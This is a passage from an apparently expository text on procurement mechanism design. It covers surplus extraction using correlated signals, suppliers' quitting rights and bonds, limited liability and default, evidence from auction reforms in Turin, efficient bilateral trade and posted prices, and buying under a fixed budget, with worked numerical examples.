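If the supplier can bear only part of this loss, the buyer can still use a smaller bet. Suppose the supplier can lose at most 0.375. The buyer pays 1 to a supplier that reports a cost of 1. If the supplier reports a cost of 2, the buyer waits for the index. If the index is high, the buyer hires the supplier for 2.125. If it is low, the buyer cancels the job and collects 0.375 from the supplier. Neither type of supplier expects any profit, and the buyer earns 1.375. The first 0.375 of liability closes half the gap between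 1.25 and 1.50, and closing the rest requires another 1.125 of liability.

Some legal systems or contracts may instead only prevent the buyer from demanding money from the supplier. The original contract meets that requirement, since its lowest payment is 0.5. But the payment after a low index becomes negative if the index's reliability falls below two thirds.

With more than two signals, the buyer must decide how to spread the penalties. Robert Gary-Bobo and Yossi Spiegel found in 2006 that the maximum loss is smallest when the buyer rewards the supplier after only one signal, the one whose probability rises fastest with cost in proportional terms, and penalises it equally after all the others. With three or more possible costs, the contract for a middling cost can tempt both cheaper and costlier firms to lie, as Danau and Vinella point out. A cheaper firm that takes it gains on the fixed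 payment and loses on the bet, and a costlier firm does the reverse. Danau and Vinella therefore use three levels of profit, with a milder outcome after the signal that points most strongly to a low cost. If even this contract would require too large a loss, the buyer orders a different quantity than it would if it knew the cost, but over a certain range of liability the supplier still earns no information rent.

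Risk aversion has a similar effect, even for a firm that could afford the loss. If a firm gives a loss of one euro the same weight as a gain of 1.5 euros, the buyer in the first example has to add about 0.17 to both payments before the firm will sign at a cost of 2, which lowers the buyer's earnings to about 1.33. If the reliability of the index is 0.55, the buyer has to add about 1.01 and is left with 0.49, so it would do better to ignore the index and offer a fixed price. When suppliers dislike losses, the buyer's earnings no longer jump at the slightest correlation.

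### Beliefs that the buyer has to guess

Zvika Neeman raised a more basic objection in 2004. The bets work because a supplier's beliefs reveal its cost, but beliefs don't always do so. Suppose some suppliers expect a high index with probability 0.75 but have a cost of only 1, perhaps because they bought their steel last year. They value every bet the same way as a supplier with a cost of 2, so any contract that supplier accepts would give them an expected profit of at least 1.

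How much this matters depends partly on how common such cases are. Lopomo and colleagues summarise the debate in a 2018 paper. Aviad Heifetz and Neeman argued in 2006 that models in which beliefs determine preferences are exceptional. Yi-Chun Chen and Siyang Xiong replied that such models, and full extraction with them, are typical under a different mathematical definition of "typical". A buyer can't learn much from either definition about the firms that bid for its contracts. If the buyer suspects that firms with similar beliefs have very different costs, it shouldn't expect the bets to work.

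Albert and colleagues (2016) answer a narrower criticism, that BIC makes a mechanism too sensitive to the prior. They argue that interim IR already makes a mechanism sensitive to the prior, so the extra sensitivity from BIC is probably minor. The first example supports them, since its contract is ex post IC and still fails when 0.75 turns out to be 0.70. But this is a reason to use BIC only if the buyer has already accepted interim IR.

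Another response is to design contracts for a whole range of beliefs, as Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon do. Suppose the buyer knows only that the chance of a high index is between 0.70 and 0.80 when the supplier's cost is 2, and between 0.20 and 0.30 when it is 1. The buyer can offer either a flat payment of 1 or a contract that pays 2.75 after a high index and 0.25 after a low one. For any beliefs in those ranges, a supplier with a cost of 2 expects no loss from the second contract, and a supplier with a cost of 1 expects no gain over the flat payment. If the true chances are 0.75 and 0.25, the buyer earns about 1.44 on average.

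The buyer earns less when the ranges are wider. With 0.60 to 0.90 and 0.10 to 0.40, the same approach gives payments of 4 and −1, and the buyer earns about 1.13, less than the 1.25 it could earn without exposing anyone to a loss. If the ranges overlap, no such contract exists. Lopomo and colleagues prove that extraction is still possible if the uncertainty is small enough but impossible if it is large enough. They count extraction as full if each type makes zero profit under at least one belief in its range, so a supplier may still profit under the others. If the ranges overlap enough, the buyer can offer only one contract, and its best choice is a fixed price under a further condition on its own beliefs. Suppliers' vague beliefs could help explain why fixed prices are so common.

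A buyer with past data could estimate these ranges. Albert, Conitzer and colleagues (2021) propose ε-robust mechanisms in *Mechanism Design for Correlated Valuations*. The designer estimates the joint distribution of types and signals, then builds a confidence set around the estimate that contains the true distribution with probability 1 − ε. The incentive and participation constraints must hold on average under every distribution in the set. The mechanism is BIC and interim IR if the set contains only the estimate, and ex post IC and ex post IR if it contains every possible distribution.

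In their example, a buyer values an object at 1 or 3, and the full surplus is 5/3. If the seller knows each type's chance of a high signal only to within 0.10, it can still earn 19/15, or about 1.27, compared with 1 from a fixed price.

Albert and colleagues also prove that the number of observations needed to get close to full extraction grows only polynomially with the numbers of types and signals if the types' beliefs are at least a minimum distance apart. Without that minimum, no procedure with finitely many observations can guarantee any fixed share of the best revenue. Arbitrarily weak correlation is therefore of no practical use, despite Crémer and McLean's theorem.

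*Optimal Auctions for Correlated Buyers with Sampling* (Fu, Haghpanah and colleagues, 2018) seems to conflict with this, because it shows how to extract the full surplus with very few observations, often just one. The seller knows that the true distribution is one of a finite list. The entry charges depend on the observations as well as on the rivals' bids, and they reduce each bidder's expected profit to zero under every distribution on the list. The seller therefore doesn't have to guess which distribution is true, when a wrong guess could make bidders expect a loss and stay away. A finite list is a strong assumption, because real estimates leave a continuous range of possibilities.

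Albert and colleagues tested their method on simulated data with 10 types, 10 signals and a correlation of 0.5, repeating each experiment 200 times. A seller that treated its estimate as exact lost money with few observations and did no better than the best ex post mechanism even after 10,000. The ε-robust mechanism matched the ex post one when data were scarce and overtook it at about 10,000 observations. Stronger correlation reduced the number needed, as did grouping the 10 signals into two when there were few observations.

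Online advertising platforms collect that much data quickly, but a road agency may award only a few dozen comparable contracts a year. Each observation must also pair a signal with a supplier's true cost, which the agency learns only if suppliers reported their costs honestly in earlier tenders.

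## Suppliers who can walk away

The bets and entry charges of the previous section help the buyer only if a supplier pays when it loses. Interim IR makes signing worthwhile for a supplier that is still unsure of its rivals' costs, but doesn't ensure that it will want to stay once it knows them. If it can leave at that point without penalty, interim IR is worth very little to the buyer, and even ex post IR may not be enough.

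A supplier can lose money for two unrelated reasons. First, its rivals' reports may turn out badly for it, as when it must do the work for a flat fee below its cost. That loss follows from the rules, and the supplier knows its size on the day of the award. Second, its own cost may rise after it signs. Decarolis (2013), in *Awarding Price, Contract Performance and Bids Screening*, studied Italian public works in which firms bid about four months before work began and then needed about six months to finish, so prices had plenty of time to move. Ex post IR rules out only the losses that rivals' reports cause.

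### Lying first and leaving later

Suppose the buyer in the running example hires the firm with the lower report, r, and bases the price on the rival's report. The winner receives r if the rival's report is in the lower half of the range from r to 1, and 1 if it is in the upper half. The price averages (1 + r)/2, as under pay-as-bid, so the rule is BIC. An honest winner never receives less than its cost, so the rule is also ex post IR.

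If the winner can quit after seeing the price, doing no work and receiving nothing, a firm with a cost of 0.7 gains by reporting 0, which always wins. Half the time the price is 1 and the firm makes 0.3. Otherwise the price is 0 and the firm quits. Its expected profit is 0.15, compared with 0.045 from reporting its true cost. Without the right to quit, the same false report would lose the firm 0.2 on average.

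Galavotti, Muto and Oyama (2008), in *On Efficient Partnership Dissolution under Ex Post Individual Rationality*, explain the gap. Ex post IR compares an honest player's payoff with its outside option, but a player with a right to quit can use it after lying as well. In procurement terms, the honesty condition becomes

E[max{m(c, b) − c·q(c, b), 0}] ≥ E[max{m(r, b) − c·q(r, b), 0}]

where E is the average over the rivals' reports b, and q is 0 or 1. A rule that is both DSIC and ex post IR always meets this condition. For every b, honesty pays at least as much as the lie and at least zero, so it also pays at least the larger of the two.

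The next table gives the best plan for a firm that has a cost of 0.7, can quit for free and faces an honest rival. If the firm is honest and never quits, it earns 0.045 under all four rules.

| Rule | Best plan with free quitting | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | Report about 0.58, return the fee and leave if chosen | 0.192 |
| Price of r or 1 | Report 0, leave if the price is 0 | 0.150 |
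| Pay-as-bid | Report 0.7 | 0.045 |
| Second-price | Report 0.7, or report less and leave if the price is below 0.7 | 0.045 |

The tie in the last row could still hurt the buyer. If the firm reports 0 and then leaves because its rival reported 0.5, the buyer has to go back to a rival that may now know it is the only bidder left.

The right to quit also undermines the use of correlation. In *Veto Constraint in Mechanism Design* (2009), Compte and Jehiel study parties who bargain over a gain of known size without an outside subsidy. Each party has private information about what it could get elsewhere and can veto the deal at the end. Compte and Jehiel show that some worthwhile deals must then fail, whatever the correlation between the parties' outside options, as long as private information is dispersed.

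One party to a contract can often quit more easily than the other. *On Quitting Rights in Mechanism Design* gives the example of labour contracts, which usually let employees leave but limit the employer's ability to replace them. Construction is similar once work has begun, since a buyer who falls out with its contractor is left with an unfinished project and no one to complete it. The resulting dispute is also hard to settle. *Conflict with Quitting Rights* considers two parties who can litigate, one of whom is better informed. If either can break off talks at any stage, no budget-balanced settlement can guarantee both of them what they would get from litigation.

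Galavotti and colleagues study a joint venture that two equal partners want to end by having one buy the other out. With private values, they find a BIC rule that always gives the venture to the partner who values it more, needs no outside money and is ex post IR. Suppose the partners' values are uniform between 0 and 1, in millions of euros. The partner with the higher report, h, then pays the other half of h − (h² − l²)/2, where l is the lower report. A partner who values the venture at 0.2 gains about €87,000 on average by reporting honestly, compared with keeping its half. If it can quit after learning the outcome, it does better to report about 0.45, which raises its average gain to about €96,000. The higher report raises the price when the other partner buys it out, and if it turns out to be the buyer, it walks away. So honest reporting is no longer the best choice under this rule when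 a partner can quit, though another rule might do better.

### Bids that cannot lose

In an ordinary tender, firms submit bids rather than report their costs. *Beyond Winner-Take-All Procurement Auctions* defines a tender's rules as ex-post safe if every firm has a way of bidding that never loses money and makes a profit against at least some rival bids. The profit condition means that bidding too high ever to win does not qualify.

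In a pay-as-bid tender, a firm with a cost of 0.7 can bid 0.75, 0.85 or 0.95 without risking a loss. It needs beliefs about its rivals to choose among these bids, but a mistake can only reduce its profit. A firm that knows nothing about its competitors can therefore enter knowing that their bids cannot make it lose money.

Firms have no such protection in contests where losers also pay. In the version that the paper analyses, the buyer sets a budget, and each firm pays its bid and receives a share of both the work and the budget equal to its share of the total bids. Suppose the budget is 10 and the whole job would cost any firm 1, leaving a gain of 9 to compete for. With ten firms, each bids 0.81 in equilibrium and makes 0.09. If two more firms join and bid the same, each firm's share of the gain falls to 0.75, so it loses 0.06. Any positive bid loses money if rivals bid enough.

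The contest keeps the buyer's spending within the budget, and a firm gains nothing by entering under several names, whereas it could profit from doing so if the buyer split the work according to pay-as-bid offers. But firms have to guess how many others will enter and what they will bid, and some will stay away.

### When the supplier's own cost rises

A bid above cost is safe only if the firm knows its cost. *Limited Liability and Mechanism Design in Procurement* (Burguet, Ganuza and Hauk, 2009) studies contracts whose cost nobody knows until after signing. The cost is the same for every firm and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Firms differ only in their assets, which are private information. A firm with assets A and a contract price P finishes the job if the cost is at most P + A. Otherwise it goes bankrupt, and the buyer takes its assets and pays for the work.

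A firm that can't lose more than its assets ignores the worst outcomes, so the poorer it is, the lower the price it will accept. In this model its expected profit is (P + A)²/2 − A, as long as P + A is at most 1, which gives these break-even prices:

| Assets | Break-even price | Chance of default at that price |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0% |
| 0.32 | 0.48 | 20% |
| 0.08 | 0.32 | 60% |
| 0.02 | 0.18 | 80% |

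The low price of 0.18 saves the buyer nothing. Including what it pays after a default, the buyer spends 0.50 on average at every price in the table, plus any bankruptcy costs.

Competition can make this worse. In a second-price tender between the firms with assets of 0.02 and 0.32, the poorer firm wins at a price of 0.48. It defaults half the time and expects a profit of 0.105. The buyer spends 0.605 on average, compared with 0.50 if it had hired the other firm at the same price.

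The buyer can't fix this by favouring firms that claim to be sound. Burguet and colleagues prove that under any incentive-compatible rule in which only the winner receives a payment, a poorer firm is at least as likely to win as a richer one. Whenever a richer firm would accept a lower price for a better chance of winning, a poorer one would too, because it has less to lose if the job turns out to be expensive. As a firm's assets rise, its expected profit falls at a rate equal to its chance of winning times its chance of default, so the information rent comes from the possibility of default.

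A buyer that only wants to avoid defaults does best by posting a price and picking a firm at random. When the richest firms are relatively rare, the buyer can do better than an auction by treating the firms with the most assets as tied, which raises the chance that one of them wins. This is true even if bankruptcy costs the buyer nothing.

The DSIC rule is more vulnerable to suppliers walking away. *Bidding into the Red* (Board, 2007) finds that, in selling auctions with limited liability, the second-price auction leads to higher prices and more bankruptcies than the first-price auction. If bankruptcy is very costly, the seller prefers the first-price auction. Burguet and colleagues note that Andreas Engel and Achim Wambach reached comparable results for procurement.

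### Low bids in Turin

Decarolis used auction reforms in Turin, Italy, to measure what low bids cost a buyer after the contract is awarded. Until 2006, Italian public bodies had to award most works contracts worth up to about €5 million through average-bid auctions, in which a formula discards the highest discounts on the ceiling price as unreliable and the highest remaining discount wins. In January 2003, after a collusion scandal, the city of Turin switched to first-price auctions, in which the highest credible discount wins. The county followed two months later. The central government challenged both reforms in court, which kept other public bodies from copying them. Decarolis compared the city and county with similar public bodies in northern Italy before and after the change, using simple contracts, mostly roadworks, worth €300,000 to €5 million.

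In the city, the switch raised the winning discount by about 13% of the ceiling price, but it also raised cost overruns by about 6% of that price and delays by about 28% of the contract period. Renegotiation therefore offset nearly half of the saving. In the county, the discount rose by about 8%, and the effects on overruns and delays were about a third as large and not statistically significant. Checking bids before the award added 35 to 59 days in the county and 24 to 34 in the city, which suggests that the county's longer screening kept out some bids that would have led to overruns or delays.

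The evidence is stronger for the fall in prices than for the effects on overruns and delays. The estimates for overruns and delays lose statistical significance when Decarolis allows each public body its own time trend, and only two bodies switched.

The buyer bears these overruns, which come from changes after the award. Rivals' reports can't cause them, since the winner of a first-price auction receives its own bid. But the data don't show whether costs rose, whether the winner had underestimated them, or whether it had always planned to ask for more. Decarolis also cites L. Cameron's 2000 study of 93 long-term power contracts in the United States, in which awarding contracts by first-price auction rather than negotiation raised the probability of a breach by 50%.

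The average-bid auction is an inefficient remedy for default. Decarolis (2017) estimates in *Comparing Public Procurement Auctions* that it fails to select the lowest bidder in two thirds of cases. Screening also has a drawback, because it requires staff. Small Italian authorities complained that they didn't have enough, and in 2011 the government let them return to average-bid auctions.

### Paying for the right to leave

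A bid bond is a sum that a firm forfeits if it wins and then refuses to sign. A performance bond covers the work itself. In the American system, a third party called the surety guarantees that the supplier will fulfil the contract. Decarolis notes that the Miller Act requires cover of 100% of the contract value. The Italian guarantees in the Turin study covered about 20%.

If a firm that quits loses a sum D, such as a bond, −D replaces the zeros in the condition for honesty with quitting rights. Pay-as-bid needs no bond, and under the rule that pays r or 1, a bond of 0.25 is enough to make honesty best for every cost. The flat fee needs a bond of 1, the highest possible cost of the job. With a smaller bond, a firm with a cost near 1 could report slightly less than 1, collect a small fee nearly every time, and forfeit the bond the few times it was chosen.

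A bond can make an average promise enforceable when the loss comes from rivals' reports or a public signal, because the buyer can work out the largest possible loss from its own rules. But firms may not be able to post a large enough bond. The bet on a weak cost index in the previous section would need a bond of up to €25.5 million on a job worth €3 million.

A rise in the supplier's own cost has no such limit, and here the surety's judgment matters more than the size of the bond. Suppose a surety can see the assets of the firm with 0.02, covers every loss beyond them and charges a fair premium. The firm then pays for its own default risk in advance, so its break-even price rises from 0.18 back to 0.50 and it loses its advantage over sounder firms. *Wild Bids. Gambling for Resurrection in Procurement Contracts* (Calveras, Ganuza and Hauk, 2004) finds that surety bonds reduce abnormally low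 tenders and sometimes eliminate them, but that cover of 100% or more can be excessive.

In *Supplier Selection and Contract Enforcement*, Giuffrida and Rovigatti (2022) estimate the effect of bonding on American federal construction between 2005 and 2015, using a change in the contract size above which bonds were compulsory. Bonding reduced delays by 10.5% and extra costs by 3.7%. After premiums, which are part of the contract price, it saved about 4% of the budget overall and 16% on mid-size projects. They find suggestive evidence that sureties achieve this by choosing firms carefully and monitoring them.

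A larger penalty for walking away doesn't always help the auctioneer. *A model of auction contracts with liquidated damages* (Waehrer, 1995) studies a selling auction in which the winner can cancel and forfeit a deposit. If the two sides can renegotiate, raising the deposit generally leaves the seller's payoff unchanged. If the seller has some bargaining power and learns something about the winner, raising the deposit lowers the seller's payoff.

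Requiring bonds for the full contract value can also drive bidders away from the largest projects. According to ENR's *Bonds on Big Projects Often Fall Short of Full Contract Value*, some American states have cut the requirement to as little as a quarter or a third of a project's cost to keep enough firms bidding. The article cites Indiana's I-69 highway as a case where the reduced requirement backfired.

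## When payments between buyer and supplier must balance

In the examples so far, everyone knew what the job was worth to the buyer. Suppose instead that a hospital wants custom software that only one firm can write. Only the hospital knows the software's value to it, v, and only the firm knows the cost, c. Nobody will subsidise the deal or take a share of it, so the firm must receive exactly what the hospital pays. The amounts v and c are independent, and each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and €1 million. If the two sides traded whenever v exceeded c, their combined gain would average about €167,000.

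If payments didn't have to balance, the hospital could pay c for each deal and the firm could receive v. Each side would then get the whole gain, v − c, so honesty would be a dominant strategy for both. Hartline (2026) points out in *Robustness in Mechanism Design* that this arrangement needs a subsidy, because the firm receives more than the hospital pays. Here the subsidy averages 1/6.

### Paying for the average effect of a report

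D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet removed the subsidy by having each side pay or receive the average effect that its report has on the other side. They set out this mechanism, the one for public goods described earlier, in *Incentives and Incomplete Information*, and Kenneth Arrow published the same idea in 1979. Pratt and Zeckhauser, in *Incentive-based Decentralization*, call the transfers expected-externality payments.

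If the hospital reports v, the firm has to do the work whenever its cost is below v. This costs the firm v²/2 on average, and the hospital pays it that amount. If the firm reports c, the hospital gets the software whenever its value is above c. This is worth (1 − c²)/2 to the hospital on average, and the hospital pays the firm that amount too. The total payment is therefore v²/2 + (1 − c²)/2, whether or not the firm does the work.

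A hospital with value v that reports r expects to gain v·r − r²/2, minus a sum it can't influence. This is highest at r = v, so the hospital does best by reporting honestly, and a similar calculation shows that honesty is also best for the firm. Payments can balance because the charge for the hospital's report depends only on that report, so the firm can receive it without any new reason to lie. Under the dominant-strategy rule, the hospital pays the firm's reported cost c, and a firm that received this payment would exaggerate its cost.

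A fixed transfer between the two sides doesn't change their incentives to report honestly either. If the firm returns 1/4, the hospital pays a net 1/4 + (v² − c²)/2, and the two sides are in symmetrical positions.

Reporting honestly is still best only on average. If the hospital's value is 0.7 and the firm's cost is 0.6, an honest hospital pays 0.315. If it learns the firm's cost, it can report a value just over 0.6, still get the software and pay about 0.25.

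Some hospitals and firms would decline to take part even if they cared only about expected profit. A hospital with value v expects a profit of v²/2 − 1/12, so it expects a loss if its value is below about 0.41. A firm expects a loss if its cost is above about 0.59. Changing the fixed sum would help one side only at the other's expense.

The mechanism also requires each player's beliefs to be known to everyone and not to depend on that player's type. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet call this condition very restrictive, and show that a weaker one is enough when there are finitely many types.

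### Why no other rule does better

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no BIC and interim IR mechanism without outside money can produce a deal exactly when the buyer's value exceeds the supplier's cost. They assume that both sides are risk-neutral, that value and cost are independent, that each has a positive density throughout an interval, and that the two intervals overlap.

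The proof applies the payment identity to both sides. With efficient trade, a firm with cost c wins the job with probability 1 − c, so it must earn (1 − c)²/2 more than a firm with a cost of 1. This difference equals the average gain from trade for that cost. Similarly, a hospital with value v must earn v²/2 more than a hospital with a value of 0, which equals the average gain from trade for that value. Each side must therefore receive the entire average gain on top of its worst type's profit. The two sides' shares would total 1/3 on average, but trade produces only 1/6. The profits of the two worst types must therefore add up to −1/6, so at least one of them would lose money and stay out.

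For other priors, the shortfall is

∫ (1 − G(t))·F(t) dt, with t running from the lowest value to the highest cost

where G(t) is the probability that the value is at most t and F(t) is the probability that the cost is. The integrand is the chance that t lies between the cost and the value, so it is positive wherever the intervals overlap.

The shortfall is also the smallest subsidy that makes efficient trade possible. In the example it is 1/6, which is also the subsidy the dominant-strategy rule requires. An outsider who pays the subsidy therefore gets the ex post guarantees at no extra cost. The two kinds of guarantee lead to different results only when payments must balance in every deal, a constraint that the equivalence theorem does not preserve.

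Efficient trade can be possible when the theorem's premises don't hold. If the cost is either 1 or 4 and the value is either 0 or 3, a price of 2 produces every worthwhile deal. If every possible cost is below every possible value, any price between the highest cost and the lowest value works. The theorem also didn't apply to the partners who dissolved their joint venture in the previous section, because each owned half and could end up as buyer or seller. The theorem assumes risk-neutral payoffs as well. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* constructs an efficient mechanism for traders whose payoffs aren't linear in money, by adjusting each side's probability of getting the good.

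### The best rule on average

Without a subsidy, some worthwhile deals must fail. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that, in the uniform case, the average gap between value and cost must be at least 1/2 among the deals that go through. With efficient trade the average gap is only 1/3. The best rule raises it to 1/2 by dropping every deal with a gap below 1/4. The hospital and the firm then trade 28% of the time, and their combined gain averages 9/64, counting the cases where they don't trade.

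They can reach this outcome with a game that Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson studied. The hospital makes an offer and the firm names an asking price at the same time. If the offer is at least as high as the asking price, they trade at the price halfway between the two. In one equilibrium, the hospital offers 2v/3 + 1/12 and the firm asks 2c/3 + 1/4, so they trade when v exceeds c by at least 1/4, at a price of (v + c + 0.5)/3.

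That price is never below the firm's cost or above the hospital's value, so the direct version of the game is ex post IR as well as exactly balanced. It isn't DSIC, because a hospital that knew the firm's cost could sometimes gain by underreporting its value. For example, with a value of 0.8 and a cost of 0.2, truthful reports give a price of 0.50, but the hospital could report 0.45 and pay about 0.38.

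### Posted prices

Hagerty and Rogerson (1987), in *Robust Trading Mechanisms*, found that if honesty must be a dominant strategy, essentially only posted prices remain. Somebody sets a price in advance, and the two sides trade if both accept it.

Suppose a rule without lotteries produces a deal when the cost is 0.2 and the value is 0.5, and another when the cost is 0.4 and the value is 0.9. Under DSIC, a lower cost or a higher value never prevents a deal, so the rule also produces one when the cost is 0.2 and the value is 0.9. The hospital's price can't depend on its own report, so it must pay the same for this deal as for the one at 0.2 and 0.5. The firm's price can't depend on its own report, so it must receive the same as for the deal at 0.4 and 0.9. Since the hospital pays what the firm receives, all three deals have the same price.

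Hagerty and Rogerson's proofs cover rules without lotteries, differentiable rules and step functions. Čopič and Ponsatí (2016), in *Optimal robust bilateral trade*, proved the general result that every rule meeting the ex post conditions is equivalent to drawing a price from a fixed distribution and posting it. For example, trading with probability v − c at a price of (v + c)/2 gives both sides the same expected profits as posting a price drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A random price can't do better on average than the best single price, because its expected result is an average of the results from single prices.

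At a price of p, the hospital and the firm together gain p(1 − p)/2 on average, which is highest at p = 1/2. The table compares the rules in the uniform case.

| Rule | They trade when | Chance of a deal | Average gain | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient trade, with a subsidy of 1/6 | v > c | 50% | 1/6 | 100% |
| Best BIC and interim IR rule | v ≥ c + 1/4 | 28% | 9/64 | 84% |
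| Posted price of 1/2 | c ≤ 1/2 ≤ v | 25% | 1/8 | 75% |
| Hospital makes a final offer | v ≥ 2c | 25% | 1/8 | 75% |
| Price drawn evenly from 0 to 1 | the price falls between c and v | 17% | 1/12 | 50% |

Under every rule without a subsidy, the average gap among completed deals is exactly 1/2, so the rules differ only in how often the two sides trade. The best average rule yields about €15,600 more per potential deal than the posted price. Since the best average rule is ex post IR, the whole difference comes from the stronger honesty condition.

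Other priors can make the difference much larger. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient*, prove that the best BIC and interim IR rule secures at least half of the possible gains under every prior, and that no higher share can be guaranteed. Posted prices guarantee no fixed positive share. If the gains come equally from 20 kinds of deal whose ranges between cost and value don't overlap, any single price allows at most one kind to trade, which secures at most a twentieth of the gains.

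*The Exact Welfare Guarantee of Fixed-Price Bilateral Trade* (2026) gives a more favorable figure, showing that the best posted price always secures at least 73.8% of the possible welfare. But that welfare includes the item's value to a seller who keeps it. This makes sense for a house sale, but in procurement a firm that doesn't get the job has no item to keep.

### Who has to know the prior

With a posted price, the buyer needs to know only its own value and the supplier only its own cost, but whoever sets the price needs to know something about both. Hartline cites a 2008 result by Preston McAfee that a price between the median cost and the median value secures at least half of the gains from trade, if the median cost is the lower of the two.

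In the split-the-difference game, by contrast, the organiser needs no information, but the hospital and the firm need the prior to work out their bids. They also have to settle on the same equilibrium. In one equilibrium, the hospital always offers 0 and the firm always asks 1, so they never trade, yet neither can gain by changing its bid alone.

Suppose the designer, the hospital and the firm all believe that values and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, but the true range is different. The hospital and the firm still report honestly, and the next table shows the share of possible gains they achieve.

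| True range of both value and cost | Trade if v ≥ c + 1/4 | Posted price of 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 (as believed) | 84% | 75% |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0% | 75% |
| 0.5 to 1 | 50% | 0% |

The 84% falls to zero when the true range is so narrow that the gap never reaches 1/4. The posted price does better when the range shrinks around 1/2 but fails completely when costs and values both shift upwards.

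If the hospital and the firm know the true range and only the designer is wrong, they can scale their bids in the split-the-difference game to the new range, which brings the share back to 84% in every row.

A mistaken belief on one side may do only modest damage. Suppose the range is 0 to 1 but the hospital believes that costs never exceed 0.5. Under the direct version of the best average rule, a hospital with a value above 0.75 then reports 0.75, since it sees no point in paying more. If the firm still reports its cost honestly, the share falls from 84% to 78%, which is still higher than under the posted price.

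Another option is to pick one side at random and let it make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. That side needs to know the prior over the other side's value or cost, but the designer doesn't. Hartline reports that, for any independent priors, this achieves at least half the gains from trade of the best BIC rule and at least 37% of all possible gains.

These guarantees assume equilibrium play. Crawford (2015), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading*, replaces that assumption with a model in which people reason only a limited number of steps about each other. If the designer can't observe how many steps each side takes, only randomly drawn posted prices make it optimal for both sides to report honestly.

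### Partial deals and leftover money

The posted-price result also holds for purchases of several units. *Multidimensional Bargaining and Posted Prices* (Hagen and Hernando-Veciana, 2021) allows the seller any convex cost function and the buyer any concave value function over several goods. Under the ex post conditions and exact balance, a rule without lotteries must fix a bundle and a price per bundle in advance. Each side then says how many bundles it wants to trade, and they trade the smaller number. *Optimal Robust Divisible Mechanisms for Public Goods* (Andreyanov, Copic and Jeong) reaches a similar result for a divisible public good, where a simple posted price is best for any prior.

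A narrower set of possible types leaves fewer lies to deter, so other rules can also meet the requirements. Du and Zhu, in *Bilateral trading in divisible double auctions*, study two traders who each submit a schedule of quantities and prices for a divisible good. They find a family of equilibria in which neither trader would change its schedule after learning the other's information, though the traders exchange less than the efficient quantity.

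Giving up exact balance also helps, if a third party may keep leftover money but never has to add any. Schwartz and Wen (2018), in *Robust Trading Mechanisms with Budget Surplus and Partial Trade*, showed that a DSIC rule of this kind can beat every posted price. Babaioff, Nisan and Shaulker (2026), in *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade*, explain how. Suppose the cost is 0 or 0.51 and the value is 0.49 or 1. A posted price can produce the deal between 0 and 0.49 or the deal between 0.51 and 1, but not both. A lottery can produce each of them with probability 0.98, as long as the two sides always trade when the cost is 0 and the value is 1. (For a divisible job, the lottery can be a purchase of 98% of the quantity.)

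In this small case, the third party keeps the whole gain from the two extra deals, so the hospital and the firm are no better off. Babaioff and colleagues show that with a long chain of such steps, both sides can gain arbitrarily more than under any balanced DSIC rule, even if value and cost are independent. But no DSIC rule of this kind can guarantee a fixed share of the possible gains for every prior. Leftover money doesn't help under BIC, because a balanced rule can always do as well.

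The conflict between balance and efficiency shrinks as the number of traders, N, grows. Andreyanov and Sadzik (2021) construct exchange mechanisms that meet every constraint ex post by adding quadratic taxes to the dominant-strategy payments. The resulting allocation's distance from the efficient one is proportional to 1/N plus a bound on how much any trader's information affects another's value.

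## Buying under a fixed budget

A buyer with a fixed budget may spend less than the budget but never more. This is a looser limit than when one buyer and one supplier trade without outside money, where payments must balance in every deal. The equivalence between BIC and DSIC mechanisms doesn't cover a spending ceiling, so the buyer can do better with a BIC mechanism, whose guarantees hold only on average, even when costs are private and independent.

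Suppose a health agency wants 100,000 doses of a vaccine, values each at €5, and has €150,000 to spend. Two suppliers can each make any number of doses, at a cost of either €1 or €2 per dose, with equal probability.

If no supplier may ever lose money, the agency can't buy everything when both have a cost of €2, because the doses would cost the suppliers €200,000 to make. It buys 75,000 in that case and 100,000 in the others, or 93,750 on average. If honesty and participation only have to pay on average, the agency can buy all 100,000 doses every time:

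| Costs per dose | Who makes the doses | What the agency pays |
|---|---|---|
| Both €1 | Half each | €75,000 each |
| €1 and €2 | The cheaper firm | €125,000 to the cheaper firm, €25,000 to the other |
| Both €2 | Half each | €75,000 each |

A high-cost firm loses €25,000 when its rival also has a high cost and receives €25,000 for doing nothing when its rival has a low cost, so it breaks even on average. A low-cost firm expects a profit of €25,000 whether it reports its cost truthfully or claims a cost of €2. The agency always spends exactly €150,000, and its average surplus is €350,000 instead of €337,500. It might have trouble justifying to an auditor the €25,000 it pays a firm for doing nothing.

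### Small, large and middling budgets

Belloni and colleagues solve the general version of this problem. A buyer with a budget of B wants up to D units of a uniform good. Each supplier has a constant cost per unit, drawn independently from the same distribution over a known range, and the buyer values the good enough to buy from even the most expensive supplier. The solution depends on b = B/D, the budget per unit wanted. In the vaccine example, suppose costs are now spread evenly between €1 and €2.

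If b is at least €2, the budget covers every dose even at the highest possible cost, so it never binds. The second-price auction is then the best mechanism, with or without the ex post conditions.

If b is €1 or less, the agency can never afford all the doses. Its best option is then what Belloni and colleagues call a second-unit-price auction, in which the cheapest supplier receives the whole budget and delivers as many doses as that buys at the second-lowest reported cost. With a budget of €80,000 and costs of €1.20 and €1.60, the cheaper firm delivers 50,000 doses. The payment is now fixed and the quantity varies, but the winner still can't influence its price per dose, so reporting costs truthfully is a dominant strategy. Here too, the buyer loses nothing by requiring the ex post conditions.

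In between, neither auction works. With a budget of €150,000, the second-price auction would cost €180,000 if the two costs were €1.70 and €1.80. The second-unit-price auction would order 125,000 doses if they were €1.10 and €1.20, and the agency has no use for the extra 25,000. The best mechanism now depends on which guarantee the buyer requires:

| Budget for 100,000 doses | Best rule if guarantees hold on average | Best rule if they hold ex post |
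|---|---|---|
| Up to €100,000 | Second-unit-price auction | The same |
| €100,000 to €144,000 | The cheapest firm gets the whole budget, for a quantity that depends only on its own report | Partial dual sourcing |
| €144,000 to €167,000 | A mixture of the rules above and below | Partial dual sourcing |
| €167,000 to €200,000 | The cheapest firm makes every dose, and the agency spreads payments over both firms | Partial dual sourcing |
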